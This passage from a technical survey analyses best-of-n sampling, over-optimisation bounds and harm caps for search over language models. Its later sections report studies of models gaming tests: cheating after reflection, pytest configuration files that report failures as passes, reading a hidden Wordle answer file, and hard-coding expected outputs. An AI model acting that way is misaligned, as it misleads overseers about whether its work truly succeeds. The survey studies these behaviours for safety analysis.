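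Their theory assumes that true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The KL part is the square-root bound from earlier. For the other part, M comparisons include at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of 2pM normal variables grows like the square root of log(2pM).

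This limit therefore rises very slowly with more data. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence worth using grows like ln(pM), so for best-of-n, the useful n grows at most in proportion to the amount of relevant data.

The measured peaks fitted a straight line in √(ln M) very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A line in ln M fitted almost as well (0.990), while lines in √M and M fitted much worse. With the two larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(ln M). When Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the preference labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963, slightly below the 0.97 to 0.99 reported in their abstract.

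The theory bounds how high true reward can peak but does not explain why it then falls. It assumes a proxy that scores each response by its exact expected true reward given the data, so selecting harder on that proxy never lowers true reward on average. In experiments, true reward falls because the reward models make worse use of their data than this proxy does.

### Why best-of-n loses quality when n is too large

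Huang and colleagues explain the fall by comparing best-of-n with a good policy that the operator would like to match. The regret is the good policy's average true reward minus the search's. Let C be the good policy's coverage, meaning its average density ratio to the base model, and let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error over the base model's responses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and n is sufficiently large compared with C, the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

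C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε · √n

The first term falls as n grows, because the candidates become more likely to include a response as good as the good policy's. The second term is the cost of the scorer's errors, and it comes from the chi-squared divergence. For any policy p, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[|error|] ≤ ε · √(mean density ratio of p)

The mean density ratio for best-of-n can reach about n/2. Best-of-1,000 can therefore make the average error about 22 times ε, although its KL divergence is only 5.91 nats.

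With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constant and the logarithm, the two terms are as follows.

| n | C/n | ε√n | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second term reflects a real effect. Suppose that ordinary responses have a true reward and a score of 0.5, but one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 0.2 and a score of 0.516. The scorer's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-1,000 returns an overrated response in 63% of runs, so its average true reward is 0.19 below 0.5, compared with 0.0003 below for the base model.

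Huang and colleagues prove that, on some problems with good coverage, the regret of best-of-n is at least of the order of ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, whatever n is. A better algorithm can reduce it to the order of ε. If the scorer's error ε fell by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-n would improve only by a factor of about 100. The difficulty is that best-of-n can find better responses only by increasing n, which also increases its exposure to the scorer's errors.

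Best-of-n does much better when the good policy's largest density ratio is close to its average. This holds for tasks with right and wrong answers, because a policy that samples only correct answers makes them all more likely by the same factor. With a well-chosen n, the guarantee for best-of-n is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. But choosing n well requires knowing roughly how common correct answers are and how large the scorer's error is.

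### A pessimistic selection rule

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles of n. It aims for the policy that maximises

E[score] − (γ/2) · χ²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the base model. The best policy has a simple density ratio:

p(y)/p₀(y) = max{0, (s(y) − τ)/γ}

This is a truncated linear function of the score. Responses that score below τ get zero probability, and above τ the ratio rises in proportion to the score. The constant τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm approximates this policy in four steps:

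1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the τ for which the average of max{0, (s − τ)/γ} over these responses is exactly 1. This takes little more than sorting the scores.
3. Draw new responses one at a time. Accept each with probability equal to its weight, max{0, (s − τ)/γ}, divided by the largest weight that any score could have.
4. Return the first accepted response. If the algorithm rejects N in a row, return one more sample without checking it.

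The three-patch example shows the effect of γ. As before, the scorer is wrong only about patch C, whose true utility is 0.

| γ | τ | A: partial fix | B: full fix | C: edited tests | Density ratio at C | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.041 | 82.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.441 | 53.1% | 41.3% | 5.6% | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.03 | 0.61 | 0% | 87% | 13% | 13 | 0.78 |
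| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 | 0 |

Best-of-n's average utility peaks at 0.69 when n = 16 and falls almost to zero by n = 1,000. The pessimistic rule with γ = 0.03 reaches 0.78 and stays close to that value however many responses are drawn, because a larger N only brings it closer to its target policy. The rule still fails if γ is too small. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would reach 0.81 here, because its cutoff happens to fall exactly between A and B.

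### Why the penalty works

The penalty is large enough to cover the damage that the scorer's errors could do. Let C_p be the mean density ratio of a policy p, which equals 1 + χ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound and the fact that a product is at most half the sum of the squares,

E[utility] ≥ E[score] − ε√C_p ≥ E[score] − γC_p/2 − ε²/(2γ)

The right-hand side is the algorithm's objective minus a constant, so maximising the objective maximises a guaranteed lower bound on true utility. Huang and colleagues call the method pessimistic for this reason.

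The chosen policy's objective is at least as high as that of the good policy with coverage C. The scorer can underrate the good policy by at most ε√C on average, so

regret ≤ ε√C + γC/2 + ε²/(2γ)

The sum of the last two terms is smallest at γ = ε/√C, where it equals 2ε√C. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4 when C is at least 16, so the rule is optimal up to a constant factor. The actual algorithm needs on the order of √C/ε draws, times a logarithmic factor, to come close to this guarantee. Any method that learns only from samples and scores needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws.

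For the patches, ε is 0.1, and a policy that always returns patch B has a coverage of 11.1. The recommended γ is then 0.03, the best value in the table. The guarantee is weak in this case because it allows a regret of 0.67, which would leave utility below the base model's. The actual regret is 0.12. An operator who doesn't know ε or C has to find γ by trial and error.

The rule directly limits the chi-squared divergence, but it limits the density ratio too. The constant τ is never less than the base model's average score minus γ, so no density ratio exceeds

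1 + (s_max − E₀[s])/γ

For scores between 0 and 1 with a base average of 0.5, the cap on the density ratio is 6 at γ = 0.1 and 51 at γ = 0.01. Tilted policies with KL penalties of the same strengths can have density ratios of up to 148 and 5 × 10²¹. Huang and colleagues point out that simulating a tilted policy by rejection sampling may therefore take exponentially many draws. They add that on some problems, no KL penalty gives a guarantee of the 2ε√C type, however well it is tuned.

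### Tests on mathematics and science questions

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics), and mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU (a multiple-choice benchmark). They sampled 20,000 responses per prompt and used four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample from Phi-3-Mini, a small open-weight model.

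| Task and rule | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | Armo-RM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-8,192 | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-8,192 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

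The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges overlap in all except GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. The comparisons also favour the rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best γ for each case but kept n at 8,192. The experiment still shows that, with a weak reward model, selection with a large n can be worse than no selection.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal in that case. They expect larger gaps on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but have not tested this.

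### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n weakens selection in another way, by drawing n candidates and picking one at random with probability proportional to exp(s/λ). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as the temperature λ goes to zero, and a plain sample from the base model as λ grows.

With λ fixed and n growing, the output distribution converges to the tilted policy, with 1/λ as the strength of selection. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, prove that for scores between 0 and 1 the KL divergence from the tilted policy to soft best-of-n is at most

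sinh²(1/(2λ))/n

In general, no bound on the divergence can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of candidates. A hundred candidates bring the divergence below 0.014 nats at λ = 0.5, but it takes about 550,000 to guarantee 0.01 nats at λ = 0.1.

This theorem measures the distance to the tilted policy, so it doesn't limit the departure from the base model. The density-ratio cap of n does limit it, because the cap applies to any way of picking one of n samples. Given the same candidates, ordinary best-of-n always returns a score at least as high as soft best-of-n does, and under both rules the density ratio increases with the score. Soft best-of-n therefore spreads its probability more evenly over the ranking, and its KL and chi-squared divergences can't exceed the bounds for best-of-n.

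The temperature adds a second cap. An output's chance of selection is highest when it scores 1 and all its competitors score 0, which gives

p(y)/p₀(y) ≤ n · exp(1/λ) / [exp(1/λ) + n − 1]

At n = 1,000 and λ = 0.5, the cap is 7.3, so the KL divergence is at most 2 nats. At λ = 0.1, the cap is 957, so the temperature gives almost no extra protection.

The next table compares the limits for scores between 0 and 1. Here m is the base model's average score and G is the gain in average score over m.

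| Rule | KL divergence at most | Mean density ratio at most | Density-ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | ln n − (n − 1)/n | n²/(2n − 1) | n |
| Soft best-of-n | As for best-of-n | As for best-of-n | The smaller of n and exp(1/λ) |
| KL penalty of strength λ | G/λ | As for the cap | exp[(1 − m)/λ] |
| Chi-squared penalty of strength γ | ln(1 + G/γ) | 1 + G/γ | 1 + (1 − m)/γ |

At a fixed temperature, adding candidates eventually stops making selection stronger, so true quality settles at the tilted policy's level. Whether that level is past the peak depends on λ. Aouad and colleagues provide some evidence on this from experiments with soft best-of-8,192, in which they selected among 8,192 stored responses using exponential weights and chose the best temperature for each proxy. The peaks followed the same √(ln M) pattern as for ordinary best-of-n.

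### Choosing n from logged data

An operator can also keep ordinary best-of-n and try to stop sampling where quality peaks. The operator can't find this peak from the score, which keeps rising after quality starts to fall. Schweisthal and colleagues instead use logged data, where each prompt has one response from the base model and a measured outcome, such as whether the answer was correct.

Logged outcomes can be used to estimate the quality that best-of-n would have had for each candidate n. First, a predictor estimates the quality of the best-of-n winner from a pool of extra samples. The prediction errors on the logged responses are then used to correct this estimate. Each error is weighted by the logged response's density ratio under best-of-n, which is estimated from the response's rank in the pool. On average, the correction removes the bias in the predictions, even if the predictor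 is poor. In a simulation with a flawed predictor and n = 256, the uncorrected estimate was wrong by 0.369 on average and the corrected one by 0.003.

The estimates become less precise as n grows because the chi-squared divergence increases. The weights have a mean square of about n/2, so if prediction errors are unrelated to rank, 1,000 logged prompts at n = 256 make the correction only about as precise as eight direct observations would. In the simulation, the 95% interval was about nine times as wide at n = 256 as at n = 8.

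Choosing the n with the highest estimate can therefore select one that scored well only by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues' safer rule computes a lower confidence bound on each n's improvement over a single sample, adjusted for comparing many values of n. It picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is positive, which covers the case where the scorer is so poor that n = 1 really is best. With enough logged data, the probability that the chosen n is at least as good as a single sample is about 95%, or another confidence level set by the operator.

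Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B as the base model and OASST as the scorer, a pairing in which a larger n can reduce accuracy. Always using n = 256 often did worse than a single sample, and so did choosing n from uncorrected predictions. Choosing the highest corrected estimate did worse than a single sample less often, and the safer rule less often still. Their "harm rate" is the share of trials in which the chosen n had lower average quality than n = 1, and does not measure dangerous outputs. Their guarantee also concerns average quality over prompts, so a rare harmful output can still become up to n times as likely.

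### Adapting n to each prompt

Other methods choose n separately for each prompt to save computation. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw a first batch of responses, measure how long it takes, and draw a second only if the expected gain in score is worth the extra computation and delay. They measure scores by quantile under the base model, so the same settings work for different prompts and reward models.

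On this scale, a program that draws one response at a time and ignores delay is a quantilizer. If the best response so far is at quantile u, one more draw raises the quantile by (1 − u)²/2 on average. With a penalty of k per draw, the program should stop once the best response is in the top √(2k). For k = 0.0003, this is the top 2.4%, which caps the density ratio at about 41. The two-batch rule caps the ratio at the largest total number of responses it may draw.

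These caps depend on the price of computation, not on the scorer's accuracy. Jacobson and colleagues' rule balances score against cost without observing true quality, so it can't detect when further search on a prompt has begun to lower that quality. To avoid over-optimisation, an operator still needs measured outcomes, as in Schweisthal and colleagues' method, to limit the total.

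## Which premises of the bounds hold in deployed search systems

The density-ratio cap of n holds only if every candidate follows the base model's distribution for the same prompt. To turn the cap into a limit on harm, an operator also needs the harm's base rate and an environment that responds to search as it would to ordinary use. Plain best-of-n meets the sampling premise, but many current systems that search for computer code don't, because they show the model its earlier attempts.

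### What the model sees when it writes a candidate

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares two ways to spend a fixed number of attempts. Parallel sampling draws every attempt from the original prompt. Sequential refinement does this only for the first attempt, then draws each later one from the original prompt plus the previous attempt and any test result for it.

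Several search systems for code use some form of refinement. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyses evolutionary systems, which keep a population of programs and prompt a model to modify the better ones.

| System | What a new candidate builds on | What the system returns |
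|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | The prompt only | The highest-scoring candidate |
| AIDE | A promising earlier program and its ancestors | The highest-scoring program |
| Linear | The latest version | The latest version |
| Autoresearch | A single chain of revisions | The best version so far |
| OpenEvolve | Programs from an archive | The highest-scoring program |

The proof of the cap still works for these systems, but the base rate in it changes. Let hₖ be the context from which the search draws candidate k. The search returns one of its n candidates, so for any set E of outputs,

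P(E) ≤ E[P₀(E | h₁) + P₀(E | h₂) + … + P₀(E | hₙ)]

The limit is n times the average base rate over the contexts that the search created. Suppose a harmful output has a base rate of one in a million for the original prompt but one in a hundred once the context contains a failed attempt. For ten successive versions, the limit is then about 9%, but someone who measured only the original prompt would calculate 0.001%.

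An operator can instead treat a whole chain of revisions as one text and compare it with a chain produced without selection. This works for AIDE, which shows the model only the new program's ancestors, but the much larger cap for adaptive stepwise search then applies. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, with 100 iterations per run. The chain from the starting program to the winning one had a median length of six steps on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. For 100 draws and a chain of six, the adaptive cap is about 1.2 billion. If a system also shows programs from other branches to the model, even this version of the premise fails.

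### How behaviour changes under revision

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) measured how revision affects the rate of one kind of cheating. In their main task, a user asks a model to check that a list of preparations for an expensive experiment is complete. Some items were the model's own job and haven't been done, but the model earns a high reward only if it makes the list look complete. In one condition, the model gets a single attempt. In the other, the system shows it the reward after each failed attempt, asks it to reflect on how to do better, and lets it try again in the same context.

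OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of 512 runs with reflection. The larger gpt-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts. With reflection, the cumulative rate for the other models in the study was as high as 97%. Since gpt-4o-mini had no cases in 10,000 attempts, the 95% upper limit on its single-attempt rate is about 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would include a cheat at most 0.3% of the time, and it would take about 67 attempts to reach 2%. A few extra attempts therefore can't easily explain the higher rate under reflection.

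McKee-Reid and colleagues made these tasks solvable only by cheating, so the result is a poor guide to how often models cheat in ordinary work. The models also date from 2024. On a more extreme task, neither of the two models tested rewrote its own reward function through reflection alone.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested newer models that read other agents' code. They first trained small open-weight models that learned to defeat a test suite. One model usually added a configuration file that makes pytest, a testing tool for Python, report failed tests as passed. They then gave other models three, five or ten of this model's passing programs for different tasks as references. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check.

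In a second version of the experiment, models whose first submission failed received the test output and revised their code. The table gives the results with ten references.

| Model | Hacks among all first submissions | Initially failed episodes with a hack during revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% |
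| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% |

The two columns have different denominators, so they can't be compared to measure how much revision raises or lowers a model's rate. In the GPT-5.5 row, hacking is rare on first submissions but frequent among the episodes that reach revision. The 24.9% estimate is rough, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points between runs. Reading other agents' code doesn't by itself explain the hacks, because copying was close to zero when the references came from models that had received only one of the two training stages used to produce the hacking model.

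Hu and colleagues also derive when hacks spread through a chain of coders, each of whom reads k passing programs from the one before. Let x be the small share of hacks among those programs, θ the chance that a coder hacks when exactly one of its references does, and u the chance that it passes the tests when none does. About kx of the coders see one hacked reference, so new hacks make up kxθ of all attempts. Only passing programs go forward, which means dividing by u. The share of hacks is therefore multiplied at each step by about

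R = kθ/u

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if the coder passes 80% of the time and 1.67 if it passes 30% of the time. Hacks die out in the easy case and spread in the hard one, even though the model's tendency to copy them is the same. Hu and colleagues estimated R above 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks when the code contained comments justifying the hack, and the model's hack rate did rise along the chain.

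The contaminating context can also be the model's own history. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), three models played ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of earlier games and access to a hidden file containing the answer. The models often played several games before they first read the file, and after that they almost always read it again. Measuring only the first game would have underestimated the later hacking rate. In separate experiments, hacking became more common as games became harder, so a base rate from easy tasks may be too low for the difficult tasks on which people use search.

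Revision doesn't always move outputs far. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that when a model repeatedly revised its own answers on one benchmark, the information gain levelled off immediately. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the weaker results of sequential sampling mainly to limited exploration. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, about 30% of the lines a typical search added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. A search that explores little can still cause harm often. The Wordle players, for example, explored less once they had found the file, and repeated the hack.

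### How many clean samples a guarantee needs

Even with a fixed context, the operator must know the base rate a to compute the cap. The probability that m independent samples contain no harmful output is (1 − a)ᵐ, which falls to 5% when a is about 3/m. A tester who finds none in m samples can therefore set a 95% upper limit of about 3/m on the base rate.

To guarantee a harm rate below one in a thousand after best-of-1,000, the operator needs a base rate below one in a million, and establishing that takes about three million clean samples. In general, a search with cap K and a tolerated rate δ needs about 3K/δ clean samples. The next table uses δ = 0.001.

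| Search | Cap | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 48,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100 adaptive draws, chain of six | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| Best-of-16 on each of ten blocks | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.3 × 10¹⁵ |

The samples for best-of-n can come from different prompts. The cap holds for every prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts, and a tester can draw one sample for each of three million typical queries. A person or a program then has to check every sample. If the checker recognises only half of the harmful outputs, the upper limit doubles to 6/m.

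This approach is impractical for deep stepwise search. A tester who drew and checked a million complete texts per second would need about a century for the last row. For harms that happen in a single step, 480,000 clean samples of a step would be enough for ten steps of best-of-16, but the operator would need that assurance for every state the search can reach.

Testing the whole search system directly often takes less work. If 3,000 independent runs produce no harmful output, the 95% upper limit on the system's rate of harmful output is one in a thousand, however deep the search is. For best-of-1,000, those runs use three million candidates, as many as before, but the tester has to check only the 3,000 winners. However, the result applies only to the scorer, settings and kinds of prompt in the test, whereas a limit based on the cap would still hold if the scorer changed.

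In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extrapolation to try to go beyond what a tester can observe. For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model produces a particular harmful output. They can measure even tiny probabilities because they read p from the model instead of waiting for the output to appear. They convert p to −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest values to the logarithm of how rare such values are among queries, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

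In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The method predicted some behaviours across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. It could therefore reduce the number of test queries needed for a best-of-n guarantee, though the guarantee would be less certain. Its range still falls far short of a cap of 10¹², and it assumes that test queries and real queries follow the same distribution, which is no longer true when the system revises.

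### Tools and other environments

An agent's run contains the results of its actions as well as the model's text. If aₜ is the model's action at step t, hₜ the history before it and oₜ the environment's response, the probability of a run is the product of the terms p(aₜ | hₜ) and e(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ). The terms for the environment are the same with and without search, provided that its responses depend only on that run's own history. They then cancel in the density ratio:

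p(run)/p₀(run) = Π p(aₜ | hₜ)/p₀(aₜ | hₜ)

Best-of-16 over complete agent runs makes any particular run at most 16 times as likely as it is under the base model, even if the environment is random or unknown to the operator.

This condition holds if each candidate works in its own fresh copy of the environment. It fails if candidates share a database that one of them can change, or a website that blocks visitors after too many requests. It also fails if candidates share notes. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, two agents recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory, and some target agents copied hacks from that memory.

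The cap holds even if a candidate corrupts its own test result, because it holds for any scorer. But if the system left a candidate's configuration file in a shared folder, the file could also alter the tests for later candidates. Those candidates would then receive responses that no isolated run would have produced.

The bounds also describe only the output that the search returns, so they don't cover the effects of discarded candidates' actions, such as sending an email. If one run in 10,000 deletes a customer's records, sixteen independent live runs will include such a deletion with probability 0.16%, even if the scorer always rejects it. The probability of returning a run with such a deletion would be that high only with the worst possible scorer. Operators can prevent discarded candidates from having these effects by running all candidates in a sandbox and carrying out only the winner's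 actions.

### Repeated use

All the limits so far concern one query. Jones and colleagues give the probability of at least one harmful output over many queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N),

where pᵢ is the probability for query i and the outputs are independent. If best-of-1,000 raises a one-in-a-million harm to its maximum of one in a thousand, the harm has a 63% chance of appearing within 1,000 queries and a 95% chance within 3,000. Without independence, the sum of the probabilities is still an upper limit.

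A guarantee for a whole deployment is therefore much harder to establish. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million queries with best-of-16, the base rate would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Showing this with the 3/m rule would take about 4.8 billion clean samples. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

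### Whether the model or the scorer steers

Search selects among a model's own samples, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some think the model's trained dispositions still determine how the system behaves, so a model that rarely produces harmful outputs remains mostly safe under search. Others think that with enough selection, the scorer determines the system's behavior and the model only supplies the options.

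Zhao and colleagues' overall comparison supports the first reading. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of separate features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. They conclude that the search algorithm affected the gap between visible and hidden scores less than the model's capability did. With the agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search programs, including Linear, which never selects by score. However, all the agents could work towards the visible tests, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without pressure from the score.

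*Vulcan* (2025) describes a flaw that came from the model's own tendencies and did not depend on selection. In a fifty-round evolutionary search for rules to manage a computer's cache, every candidate under-reported the extra data it stored for each cached item. The evaluator still scored the search as 3% to 5.1% better than a simple baseline.

One of Zhao and colleagues' cases supports the second reading. During an AIDE search for a C compiler, the Codex agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that stored the expected outputs in a table. AIDE selected this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that search can "actively steer the agent away from a more genuine implementation". McKee-Reid and colleagues likewise warn against relying on alignment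 measured in single attempts.

The two readings apply to different ranges of n and the base rate a. For one selection, the scorer can make a harm common only if the harm is likely to appear among the n candidates, which requires n to be around 1/a or larger. For a plan with several steps, the rate that matters is the base rate of each required step given the earlier ones.

| Search | Base rate | Highest rate any scorer can produce | Reading it favours |
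|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.000016 | Model governs |
| Best-of-1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | Model governs |
| Best-of-1,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.63 | Scorer steers |
| Best-of-16, ten steps of probability 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Model governs |
| Best-of-16, ten steps of probability 0.16 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.53 | Scorer steers |

Greater depth has little effect on the last row. With 16 candidates per step, a scorer can complete a hundred-step plan about half the time if the base model samples each required step with probability 0.27, although the base model alone would complete the plan with probability of only about 10⁻⁵⁷.

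When search involves revision, the base rates in the table have to come from the contexts that the search creates. In Hu and colleagues' results for first submissions, GPT-5.5 hacked in 0.4% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 84.9% after reading the same kind of code, which suggests that training still matters in those contexts. But Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can also reflect a model's inability to carry out the hack.

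Whether a hack survives also depends on the available alternatives. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave a model four candidate programs, one of them from a hacking agent, along with the test results, and asked it to write the final version. When at least one honest program had also passed the tests, the final version was almost never a hack. When only the hacking agent's program had passed, several models kept hacks in the final version, most often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
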